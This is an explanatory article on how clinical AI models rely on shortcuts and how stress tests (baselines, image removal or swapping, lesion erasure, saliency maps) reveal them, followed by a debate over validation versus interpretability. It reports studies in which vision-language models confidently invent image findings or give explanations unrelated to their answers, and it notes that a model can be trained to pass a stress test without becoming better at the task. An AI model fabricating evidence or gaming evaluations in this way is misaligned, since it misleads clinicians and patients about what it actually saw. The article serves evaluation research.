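To check whether a model relies on what clinicians already suspect, developers first state at what stage of care doctors will use it, and what outcome it predicts over what period. They also trace where each important input comes from. Deleting orders from the data doesn't remove every sign of suspicion, because a worried nurse may also measure blood pressure more often. Then they test the model on predictions made before a recognition proxy, an observable event that stands in for the moment when clinicians first suspected something, such as a note that mentions sepsis, a test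 order or the start of treatment. Nobody can observe the suspicion itself, so researchers ask developers to repeat the analysis with other reasonable proxies.

The original Epic model fails this check and the updated one largely passes. But a good result shows only that the model predicts a later outcome before the proxy. Yang and colleagues require more evidence for the claim that a model recognised a change in the patient's condition before the staff did. They describe three tests:

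1. **Is there a sound reference?** Experts or validated rules judge whether the patient has departed from the expected course, using only what was in the record at each point. They don't see the model's output or what happened later.
2. **Does the model agree with it?** Researchers measure the model's discrimination, calibration and false alarms against those judgements.
3. **Did the alert come first?** Researchers compare the time of the alert with the expert judgements and the recognition proxy.

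Suppose reviewers examine the record of a patient recovering from pancreatic surgery. They see nothing abnormal at 06:00 but clear signs of a problem at 12:00. Staff ordered a scan at 18:00. An alert at 05:00 would be a forecast, since there was nothing yet to recognise. An alert at 09:00 would be ambiguous, because the problem became recognisable at some unknown time between 06:00 and 12:00. An alert at 14:00 would support the claim that the model recognised the problem, four hours before staff acted on it.

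This standard is demanding, and Yang and colleagues present no data from a trial of it. Expert reviewers cost money and may disagree. Even if they agree, they may share a mistaken idea of normal recovery. For many models, the simpler check against a recognition proxy would greatly improve on current practice.

Yang and colleagues also say that external validation addresses neither of their two questions. This is true of the usual kind, which pools predictions made before and after clinicians act. But Wong and colleagues' external validation addressed the first question by separately reporting the predictions made before clinicians acted. A validation at a hospital with different ordering habits would help answer the second.

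### When suspicion is fair evidence

A doctor's suspicion is often very good evidence of disease, and a model can use it. The Wells score explicitly includes the doctor's opinion on whether a clot is the most likely diagnosis, so the doctor knows the result isn't an independent view. This is less obvious with a sepsis alert that depends on a lactate order. The doctor who placed the order may take the alert as confirmation, even though it is partly based on their own suspicion.

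The same alert could be useful to someone else. If a night nurse orders cultures because a patient looks ill, a model could alert a senior doctor on another floor. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that hospital managers could use such predictions to plan beds and staffing, since it doesn't matter to them whether the information came from a measurement or a doctor's concern. The researchers also see a use for disagreement between models. If doctors' actions after a lung scan imply a low risk, but a model that reads the scan itself predicts a high one, somebody should look at the scan again.

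These uses still depend on clinicians' habits staying the same. If a hospital starts ordering lactate for every patient on admission, the order no longer helps identify who is ill, even though it still appears in the record.

A hospital might instead use a model only for patients staff already suspect have sepsis, to help decide whom to treat first. This is a legitimate use, but it needs its own test. In the example of 1,000 patients, 170 have a lactate order and 80 of them will develop sepsis. The model had an AUROC of 0.85 across the whole hospital, but it gives all 170 the same risk, so its AUROC among them is 0.5.

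## Which tests reveal the evidence a model uses?

To test whether a model relies on a cue, researchers break the link between the cue and the disease by holding the cue constant, reversing it or changing the input. The AUROC of 0.5 among patients who all have a lactate order comes from holding the cue constant. Because every patient has the order, it can't help the model distinguish those with the disease from those without it. All of these tests can mislead, and most work only for cues that researchers already suspect.

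### Simple baselines

The easiest test is to score a crude rule that uses only the suspected cue, such as one that predicts tumour markers from tumour grade. If the rule scores as well as the model, the model's score is no evidence that it uses anything better.

Baselines matter particularly for vision-language models, which answer written questions about images in words. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight freely available systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A language model that received only the questions got 55.3% right, which was better than two of the five vision-language models. The best of the five scored 68.8%. In 452 of the questions the finding was always present, so a program that always answered yes would have scored 100% on them. The language model scored 91.8%.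 One of the vision-language models, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes to every question.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on the text of a large collection of chest X-ray questions, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have used patterns in how people or software wrote the questions and answers. Some studies still do not test models without the images. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* acknowledges that, for this reason, it could not isolate what the images contributed.

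Matching scores don't show that a model works like a baseline, since a model that reads X-rays and a baseline that reads only the questions may both score 60% by getting different questions right.

Asadi and colleagues also used the baseline as a filter, deleting every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This cut one set of microscopy questions from 1,042 to 240. GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on the full set and 15.4% on the remainder, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The filter keeps the questions whose wording led the models to a wrong answer, so any influence of the wording now lowers their scores. The 15.4% therefore probably understates how much information GPT-5.1 gets from the images. Asadi and colleagues advise using the filtered scores only to compare the models used for the filtering.

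A baseline may also need testing. Before Zhang and colleagues used their contrast and sharpness detectors on public collections, they checked them on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, where they expected neither cue to track covid-19. The detectors had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.56. When the researchers planted the cue in one group's images, the AUROC rose to 1.00. Without the low scores at Henry Ford, a high score elsewhere could have meant the detectors were picking up the disease.

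### Holding a cue constant or reversing it

If researchers have a record of the suspected cue, they can stratify patients by it, as Dawood and colleagues did with tumour grade. The groups have to be narrow, because a model that recognises age can still distinguish patients of 61 from patients of 69 in a 60-to-69 group. The cue also has to be one that the model shouldn't need. If researchers grouped pneumonia patients by whether a lung shadow was visible, a sound model that relies on the shadow would have an AUROC of 0.5 in both groups.

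Testing a model at a well-chosen hospital can also reveal the evidence it uses. One example is the imaginary hospital C, where every patient has a portable scan. A hospital where the cue is reversed is even better. Suppose hospital E uses portable scanners for 10% of patients with pneumonia and 90% of those without it. The table shows AUROCs for a model that uses only the lung shadow and for one that also uses the scanner.

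| Model responds to | Hospitals A and B | Hospital C | Hospital E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung shadow | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Lung shadow and scanner | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.16 |

The AUROC can't distinguish the models at hospital C, but it can at hospital E. Hospitals like E are hard to find. Researchers can imitate one by selecting patients, but this changes the case mix. For example, patients with pneumonia who can walk to the radiology department may have fainter shadows, which would make the sound model do worse too.

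In the official test set for the children's X-rays that Vangala and colleagues studied, file properties no longer gave away the diagnosis. Eight networks fine-tuned on the training images still had AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.97 on this set, so they must use something other than file properties. The experiment doesn't show what that is, and the training and test sets also differ in other ways. A separate classifier could tell which set a normal X-ray came from with an AUROC of 0.898.

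### Taking the image away

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) stress-tested vision-language models on multiple-choice questions from medical journals. They first removed the images. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 questions from *JAMA*. Many of the questions describe the patient in words, so a good doctor could also answer some of them without the image.

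The researchers therefore picked 175 of the journal questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Many only ask for the diagnosis and list five diseases.

| Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% |

GPT-4o scored below the 20% expected from random guessing because it usually declined to answer without an image, which is what a doctor would want.

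GPT-5 answered 116 questions correctly with the image and 66 without it, so at least 50 of its correct answers depended on the image. The questions it answered correctly both ways are harder to interpret, because a model that can answer without the image may still use the image when it has one.

Several things could explain why the models beat chance. The prompt told them to reply only with an option, so they had to guess when unsure, and it is reasonable to base a guess on which diseases are more common or more likely to appear in a picture quiz. The questions are also public, so they may have been in the training data. One question offers carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria. Without the image, GPT-5 correctly chose dermatomyositis, and did so again after the researchers reordered the options.

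To narrow down the explanation, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with options from other questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell as they replaced more options, from 33.1% with one replacement to 24.3% with three and 20.0% with all four. This counts against base rates as the main explanation, because a common disease is still common when the alternatives change. The decline fits better with GPT-5 remembering the original questions, or using some clue in which options the journal had put together. With the image, the same replacements raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, so it could evidently use the picture to rule out unrelated diseases.

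Reordering the answer options is less informative. GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, a difference of ten questions, and o4-mini's didn't change.

### Swapping the image

For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the picture with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5 scored 83.3% with the original pictures and 51.7% with the replacements. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers conclude that the models rely on learned pairings of pictures and answers and often fail to revise their predictions when the picture changes.

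GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% after the image swap, but 51.7% is still good evidence that it uses images. Because the swap changed the correct answers, GPT-5 would have scored at most 16.7% if it had ignored the images and repeated its original answers. It must have been right both before and after the swap in at least 35% of cases.

The replacement pictures may also have been harder. The researchers found them through Google's image search, checked them by hand, and acknowledge that the difficulty may have changed. In one question, the correct answer was a malformation at the base of the brain. When the researchers substituted a picture of a cerebral aneurysm, all five models misread it and changed their answers to Paget disease, which was neither the old answer nor the new one.

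A fairer test would include a new picture of the same disease, to show how much accuracy falls just because the picture is unfamiliar. Lotfinia and colleagues included this control by replacing each X-ray with another patient's, once with the same status for the finding in question and once with the opposite status. A model that responds to the finding should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second. The table shows how many of each system's originally correct answers changed.

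| System | Same status | Opposite status |
|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier | 17.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

Mistral's answers changed about equally often in both cases. Something in the X-rays affects its answers, but it doesn't seem to be the finding. For Gemma, Qwen and the image-only classifier, the gap between the columns shows that the finding, or something that accompanies it, affects their answers.

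The direction of the X-ray beam could vary with how sick a patient is, since the sickest patients often have their X-rays taken in bed. Lotfinia and colleagues repeated the analysis on 680 questions for which all three X-rays had the same beam direction. For the systems that use the image, the gap was 16 to 34 points, compared with 23 to 42 in the full set. Beam direction may therefore explain part of the gap, though these questions may also differ from the full set in other ways.

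Unnatural inputs can give a misleading measure of how much a model relies on the image. When random noise replaced the X-rays, the image-only classifier kept 65.1% of its correct answers, even though it had no other input. It answered yes to most of the noise images, so it was still right about many patients who had the finding. The noise test alone would therefore have badly underestimated the classifier's reliance on the image. The classifier also answered yes to 84% of the questions when a photograph of a cat replaced the X-ray.

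### Erasing only the lesion

The models that Gu and colleagues tested are now well out of date. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues tested nine newer ones in October and November 2026 (*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, 2026). They used software to erase the lesion from each of 219 images (colonoscopy pictures, X-rays, ultrasound images, and MRI and CT scans) and fill the gap with plausible tissue. The models then answered a question such as "Is there a polyp in this image?"

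Editing leaves traces, and a model could learn to answer "no" whenever it detects them. The researchers therefore made a control image by filling an area of the same shape elsewhere, leaving the lesion intact. Their main measure is

evidence sensitivity gap = share of erased images where the model denies the lesion − share of control images where it denies the lesion

An answer counts as a denial if the model says that the lesion is absent or refers the case to someone else. The gap is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer or responds only to signs of editing, and 1 for a model whose answers always match whether the lesion is present.

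| Model | Correct when lesion present | Lesion reported after erasure | Lesion reported in unedited lesion-free images | Evidence sensitivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.47 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.27 |

The four models are almost equally accurate when a lesion is present, but they differ by 20 points in how often they report a lesion that software has erased. Neither an ordinary accuracy test nor removing the whole image would have revealed this difference. When the researchers showed the models a plain grey image, none reported a lesion, and all asked for a better picture.

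Models may sometimes be correct to report a finding after it has been erased. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist examined 36 of the erased images without knowing which images had been edited, and still saw the finding in 16. A brain tumour can also displace the tissue around it, and a model that infers the tumour from this displacement is using sound evidence. On the 20 erasures that the specialists accepted, the nine models still reported the finding 43.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 56.1%). This is good evidence that the problem persists in late-2026 models, although it comes from 20 images and one specialist for each kind of image.

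Gurram and colleagues then trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on edited images of the same kind. It reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions, and its gap was 0.76, far better than any commercial model's. But on 103 unedited pairs of colonoscopy frames, one with a polyp and one without, it did no better than its base model and worse than Gemini 4 Argon. Its training data included very few collapsed lungs, and it missed all 100 in one set of chest X-rays. Developers can train a model to pass a stress test without making it better at finding disease in the images that doctors use.

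### Varying how strongly a model encodes a cue

Researchers can't erase a patient's age from an X-ray the way they can erase a polyp from an image. They can check whether a network encodes age, meaning that its internal representation of the X-ray contains enough information to estimate age. But a network may encode age without using it for diagnosis.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, developed a method to tell the difference:

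1. Add a second output to the network, so that it predicts age as well as the disease.
2. Train many versions, some with a reward for encoding age and others with a penalty for it.
3. Measure how accurately a simple formula can recover age from each version's internal representation.
4. Measure how unfair each version is, meaning how much its error rates change with patients' age.
5. Test whether the versions that encode less age information are also fairer.

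If they are, the researchers conclude that training produces a shortcut based on age. Because age can be a legitimate predictor, they count relying on it as a shortcut only if doing so affects fairness without considerably improving accuracy.

Researchers trained 125 versions of a network that detects fluid around the lungs, then repeated the experiment after changing the training data to exaggerate or remove the age difference between patients with and without fluid. They also applied the method to a model that diagnoses skin conditions. A negative correlation in the table means that versions with larger errors in recovering age were fairer.

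| Task | Average age difference | Correlation | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung fluid, original data | 3 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Lung fluid, difference exaggerated | 11 years | −0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Lung fluid, difference removed | about 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 19 years | −0.18 | 0.07 |

The lung results are convincing because the researchers changed the strength of the cue themselves and the correlation changed with it. They also show why being able to recover age from a model is, on its own, a poor test of whether the model uses it. Among versions from which age could be recovered to within about nine years, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patients' age for those trained on the balanced data and 47% for those trained on the exaggerated data.

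The acne result is weak evidence against an age shortcut. Brown and colleagues found no clear sign of one and suggest looking for other causes of the model's unequal performance. But the acne value of −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that they count as a shortcut in the original lung data, and the *p*-values merely fall on opposite sides of 0.05. A weak age shortcut could well be present in both.

The method also requires a record of the suspected attribute and a training procedure that actually changes how strongly the network encodes it. Changing the encoding can be difficult. *ShortKit-ML*, a framework for detecting shortcuts, cites analyses in which traces of bias persisted in a network's representation after researchers had tried to remove them. A positive result doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does, and it applies to the training procedure rather than the particular model a hospital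 might buy. The method would also miss a shortcut that made the model equally worse for patients of all ages.

### Saliency maps

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. Researchers do not have to choose in advance which cues to check, so the maps can draw attention to a cue that nobody had thought of, such as the side markers in covid-19 X-rays. They work best for suggesting ideas that researchers can then test by editing the image.

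Some saliency maps barely depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, which destroys their ability to classify. Several popular methods still produced maps that looked much the same as before, because they mostly traced the edges of objects in the image. Other methods passed the check, so the finding is a reason to test each method before trusting it.

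Even a map that passes reveals little about whether a model uses contrast and sharpness, because these are properties of the whole image. Disease also changes local contrast on an X-ray, so a map that highlights the lungs could come from a network that detects pneumonia or from one that detects the scanner's settings. Cutting away everything except the lungs doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues cite a covid-19 model trained on lung tissue alone that had nearly perfect results on its own data but failed to generalise.

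### Written explanations

A vision-language model can write a fluent, persuasive explanation that mentions the right findings even when it has seen no image. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 200 questions about images but did not supply the images. On average, each model confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. In medical cases, the models tended to invent signs of disease, sometimes of a heart attack or melanoma.

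The small language model that outscored radiologists on X-ray questions also generated explanations, some indistinguishable from the reference explanations. It could not take images as input, so its visual descriptions cannot be accounts of how it reached its answers.

Gu and colleagues found the same problem when they read models' explanations by hand. Some correct answers came with descriptions of findings that were not in the image, or of an image that the researchers had removed. In other cases, the model examined the image step by step, misread a feature early on and then built on the mistake. For some examples, the researchers asked GPT-5 to explain itself only after it had answered, so the explanation can't have contributed to the answer. Gurram and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians judged that 35.5% of one model's correct answers came with a flawed rationale, most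 often because the model had misunderstood the image.

When Gu and colleagues asked models for step-by-step reasoning before each answer on about 100 questions, accuracy fell for every model except o4-mini. This shows that the reasoning a model writes can affect its answer, but not that the reasoning lists all the evidence the model used.

Researchers can test a model's explanation of its answer. If the explanation attributes a cancer diagnosis to a nodule in the left lung, they can erase the nodule from the scan. If the diagnosis stays the same, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. But a bad explanation doesn't prove that the model used bad evidence, because the model might have responded to a real tumour and then described it wrongly.

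### What a passed test rules out

Stress tests are best at refuting specific claims. If a model still reports a polyp after software completely erases it, the polyp was not necessary for that answer. If a network is just as accurate on X-rays without side markers, its accuracy doesn't depend on the markers. Both conclusions hold only if the change did what the researchers intended and nothing else, which is why control edits and specialists' checks matter.

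Testing one cue at a time can miss a shortcut if the model can rely on another cue instead. Suppose a network diagnoses covid-19 whenever it detects either a certain side marker or a certain scanner, and most images of patients with covid-19 have both. Covering the marker would change few diagnoses because the network could still detect the scanner, and removing the differences between scanners would change few because the marker would still be there. The network would seem to use neither cue unless the testers removed both together.

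Nor can researchers test for a cue that hasn't occurred to them, as the differences between Mount Sinai's scanners at first had not.

Passing a good set of tests should raise confidence in a model. Suppose that 30% of models rely on a serious shortcut, that the tests catch 80% of these models, and that sound models always pass. About 8% of the models that pass would rely on a shortcut (0.06/0.76). If the tests catch only 40%, the figure is about 20% (0.18/0.88). Nobody can say which figure is closer for a real model, because the share of shortcuts the tests catch depends partly on how many shortcuts nobody has thought of.

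## Must a model reason correctly for its use to be justified?

Nobody can prove that a large neural network is free of shortcuts, so a hospital that required such proof could never use one. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) describes two views of what a hospital should require instead. On the Validation View, doctors may use a model's output if the model has met the standards of safety and reliability that apply to drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, they also need an explanation of why the model produced that output.

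Neither view requires a model to reason correctly. A model's reasoning can be right or wrong whether or not people can inspect it. The readable pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as low risk, just as the researchers assumed the neural networks did, but doctors could see the problem in the readable model.

### The case for tested reliability

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) describes the argument drawn from such cases as one of consistency: if medicine accepts a drug because trials show that it works, it should accept a model on the same terms.

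Plausible mechanisms have also misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it did not. Researchers hoped that high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would prevent lung cancer, but in a trial of people at high risk, those who took them had more lung cancer and more deaths. A model therefore needs testing even when there is a medically sensible account of how it works.

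Durán and Jongsma offer a more general defence. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that doctors can justifiably believe a program's results if the program is a reliable process, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this computational reliabilism. Evidence of reliability comes from four sources:

- comparing the program's results with known solutions and with real data
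- checking whether the results depend on arbitrary features of the model
- the record of earlier successes and failures with such programs
- the judgement of experts

They also doubt that explanations can do better. If a second program explains what a network is doing, doctors need a reason to trust that program, which may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to software that explains a network from outside, but it doesn't apply to the thrombosis formula, because its eight weights are the model itself.

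Durán and Jongsma don't think a program's reliability settles what a doctor should do. Suppose a reliable program predicts that a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, and another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both are trying to be safe, and both may believe the prediction.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) also prefer validation to current methods of explanation. In a passage that Holm quotes, they ask for tests in "as many diverse and distinct populations as possible". They also want evidence that patients' outcomes improve and that marginalised groups don't suffer disproportionately, so one good external validation falls far short of their standard.

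Explanations can even make doctors' decisions worse. In a 2020 talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi described an experiment in which people were less likely to catch a model's obvious errors when they could see its formula. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) warns that doctors tend to read explanations as claims about causes. They may then reject a good model because its explanation conflicts with what they know, or trust a bad one because its explanation fits.

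Ghassemi still sees a use for explanations in auditing models for flaws and bias. On this view, investigating a model's mechanism is a job for auditors rather than for doctors treating patients.

### The case for models that people can inspect

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, agrees that explanations of black boxes are unreliable but draws the opposite conclusion, that developers should build models that people can understand without a separate explanation. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a model perfectly could replace the model, while one that matches 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten.

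One way to do this is to penalise complexity. A program searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate, as many developers assume they are, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and blood pressure. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. On data from one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate as COMPAS.

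Readability can also improve accuracy. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, where the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. The team improved performance much more by reading the models, which helped them find and correct mistakes in the data.

The pneumonia project also supports Rudin's argument, because its later readable model ranked patients about as well as the neural networks had. The evidence is weaker for images, where a single pixel has no meaning by itself. Rudin thinks image models can be interpretable in some ways without losing accuracy, but admits that interpretability is much harder to define for them.

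A doctor can also combine a readable model with other information. If a patient with a swollen leg has just spent a week in bed, the doctor can see that the thrombosis formula has no term for bed rest and treat the risk as higher than the formula predicts. With an opaque network, the doctor can't tell whether the prediction already accounts for the bed rest.

Rudin suggests a rule against deploying black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require companies to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. Supporters of the Validation View could accept either rule, since neither would require patients to give up any accuracy. The weaker rule would cost little and give hospitals a useful baseline.

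After finding that their covid-19 networks relied on shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues concluded that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their results support a narrower demand, that someone should check a model for shortcuts before a hospital uses it. Their strongest evidence came from swapping the side markers and moving the shoulders in X-ray images, which developers or regulators can do without giving doctors an explanation of every prediction.

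### Do doctors and patients need explanations?

Holm accepts that validation is sometimes enough, but argues that it isn't when doctor and patient decide together. Suppose an opaque program ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts removing both breasts first. Her doctor can tell her that the program is accurate, but not why it ranked this operation above the alternatives.

A woman choosing between treatments that a program has ranked needs more than the ranking. She mainly needs to know which outcomes the program used to rank them and how women like her have fared with each treatment. If she cares a great deal about keeping her breasts, a ranking based only on survival isn't enough for her to choose. Developers can explain what the program predicts without knowing how the network makes its predictions, and trials can compare the treatments.

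In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) worry that opaque programs hide such value judgements, for example about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life. This is a strong reason to require clear documentation, but a weaker reason to require an account of how the network works internally.

Explanations may be more useful for some data than others. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, note that a doctor can judge an explanation that picks out a patient's weight and blood glucose. An explanation that highlights a kidney on a scan is less helpful, for the same reason that other saliency maps are. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors who work with AI more accurate.

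Doctors may also refuse to use a model they don't understand. Some authors have called it a "lethal prejudice" to put interpretability before accuracy. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that preferring accurate black boxes may itself be a lethal prejudice. Suppose an opaque model would save ten lives a year if every doctor followed it, and an interpretable one would save eight. If all doctors follow the interpretable model but only half follow the opaque one, the interpretable model saves eight lives a year and the opaque model saves five.

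It is uncertain how often doctors behave like this. In research that Ghassemi presented, experts rated advice as less reliable if they thought it came from AI, but it influenced their decisions as much as it did novices' decisions. How much doctors say they trust a model may not reliably predict whether they will follow it.

### Does the drug analogy hold?

New drugs usually reach patients only after randomised trials. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there. A model with good results on old records is more like a promising drug before randomised trials than like aspirin. The aspirin analogy therefore supports the software tested in the Swedish mammography trial much better than it supports a typical externally validated model.

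A successful trial may be weaker evidence that a model will keep working than that a drug will. Véliz and colleagues note that aspirin's mechanism stays the same over time, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Even an unchanged model can stop working when its surroundings change. If hospital A started using portable scanners for everyone, the imaginary pneumonia model that detects them would do no better than guessing.

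The difference is one of degree, since a drug's effects also vary with patients' age, kidney function and other medicines. But doctors know to check a patient's kidneys before prescribing certain drugs. A manager who buys new X-ray equipment has no reason to think it might affect the pneumonia model, unless somebody has discovered that the model's predictions depend on the scanner.

Cinà and colleagues add that medicine already requires different levels of understanding for different tools. Patients can take tablets at home, but only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because these can fail in ways that someone has to control. Durán and Jongsma use a similar example to argue the opposite, noting that doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners even though few could fully explain how the machines work.

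The two examples are compatible. Scanner staff don't need to know all the physics, but they need to know what makes the scanner fail. Hospitals likewise need to know what makes a model fail. They can learn some of this by testing the model under many different conditions, and some by finding out which cues it uses.

### Would monitoring catch the failure in time?

Supporters of the Validation View can reply that hospitals should monitor their models and withdraw any that stop working. The number of patients a failing model harms before it is withdrawn depends on how quickly its mistakes become visible.

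Suppose a model selects ten patients a week for treatment, and half of them have the condition. A change in hospital routine then reduces this share to a quarter. After four weeks, staff would expect 20 of the 40 selected patients to have the condition, but they find about ten, far too few to be explained by chance. If a laboratory test confirms each diagnosis within days, the hospital can stop using the model after about a month, when about ten more people than usual have been treated needlessly. If nobody can tell who had the condition until five years later, about 660 more people than usual will have been treated needlessly before the hospital stops.

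Sometimes the mistake never becomes visible. Véliz and colleagues imagine a program that rates how serious a patient's cancer is. A toxic factory has made severe cancer common in one district, so the program is right to treat unclear scans from patients who live there as severe. After the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, the program still recommends surgery. Patients who have a harmless tumour removed stay well, so their records look like successes.

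Véliz and colleagues say only randomised trials could reveal this overtreatment. That is a little too strong, because pathologists might notice that the tumours had become less aggressive. But a hospital is unlikely to repeat a trial because a factory has closed. If staff knew the program used patients' addresses, they would have a reason to check it as soon as they heard about the closure.

### Recalibrating a model without knowing what went wrong

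Researchers often recalibrate a model after a disappointing external validation. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, object to doing this without asking why the predicted risks were wrong.

They give the example of a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. It works at hospital A but is miscalibrated at hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists assess tumours differently. Suppose the model predicts a 40% risk for high-grade tumours, but B's pathologists use "high-grade" more freely, and only 25% of the cancers they give that label return. Researchers lower the prediction to 25%. If B then adopts A's way of grading, the correct risk becomes 40% again, but the recalibrated model still predicts 25%, so a doctor who offers chemotherapy above 30% will wrongly withhold it. The original model would now be better than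 the recalibrated one, even at B.

Recalibration can also hide a shortcut. The imaginary network uses both the lung shadow and the type of scanner. At hospital C, where every scan is portable, its predicted risks are much too high. Dividing the predicted odds by nine corrects them perfectly, but this correction could fail if the hospital later replaced all its portable scanners with fixed ones.

| | Patient with a lung shadow | Patient without one |
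|---|---|---|
| True risk of pneumonia | 85% | 15% |
| Original prediction at hospital C | 98% | 61% |
| Prediction after recalibration | 85% | 15% |
| Recalibrated prediction with the new scanners | 6.5% | 0.2% |

The recalibrated model would pass any test of calibration at hospital C until the new scanners arrived. It would then predict almost no risk of pneumonia for a patient whose risk was 85%. Researchers who knew why the original predictions were too high would have dropped the model, or retrained it so that the scanner didn't affect its predictions.

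Finding the cause can also help other hospitals. Swaminathan and colleagues describe research on models that predict prostate biopsy results. Family history of prostate cancer had a larger weight in data from ordinary clinics than in data from research studies. The studies recorded every affected relative, while clinics tended to note only striking cases, such as a close relative who had an aggressive cancer when young. Anyone who knows this can choose a suitable model for a new clinic without collecting more data. By contrast, validating a sepsis model at every American hospital with an intensive care unit would take about 5,000 studies, and many of these units have fewer than five beds.

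The argument is convincing, but it doesn't show that recalibration should always wait. Finding a cause takes expertise and good data, and in the meantime doctors are using risk estimates they know are wrong. A hospital could adjust the estimates temporarily while it investigates. Swaminathan and colleagues don't oppose recalibration itself, and they think even a partial understanding of the cause is useful. Often the cause is how a hospital grades tumours or records family history, so researchers can find it without understanding every part of the network.

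### What the disagreement turns on

The two sides often have different uses in mind. Suppose a program decides only the order in which radiologists read the day's scans. Radiologists still look at every scan within hours, so they catch most mistakes quickly, and the main harm is delay. Good test results and routine monitoring are probably enough to justify using the program, even if nobody knows which cues it relies on.

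A program that decides which pneumonia patients can go home needs much more scrutiny. Its mistakes may become apparent only when patients die, and external validation would not have revealed the danger to patients with asthma. Developers need either to test the new policy in a trial or to understand the model well enough to see that it has learned the effect of treatment.

Whether using a model is justified also depends on the alternatives. Doctors have little reason to rely on an opaque prediction of a tumour's mutations when a laboratory can test for them. But if the only alternative is a guess, refusing to use a well-tested model because nobody can explain it could harm the patient.

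Even a randomised trial can justify using an opaque model in hospitals like those in the trial only while their equipment, patients and treatments stay much the same. The case for investigating how a model works is strongest when conditions often change, mistakes take years to appear, the score decides who gets treatment and no better test exists. Many models that predict long-term risk fit most of this description. But their inputs are often a short list of meaningful facts, and Rudin's case for readable models is also strongest for such inputs.

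### What guidelines and device rules ask

Research guidelines cover validation in much more detail than mechanism. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for reporting studies of prediction models, includes items on describing the data, reporting calibration as well as discrimination, and identifying differences between the development and test data. It also includes providing the full model so that others can test it. Researchers can do this for a neural network by sharing a file of its millions of numbers, even though nobody can interpret them.

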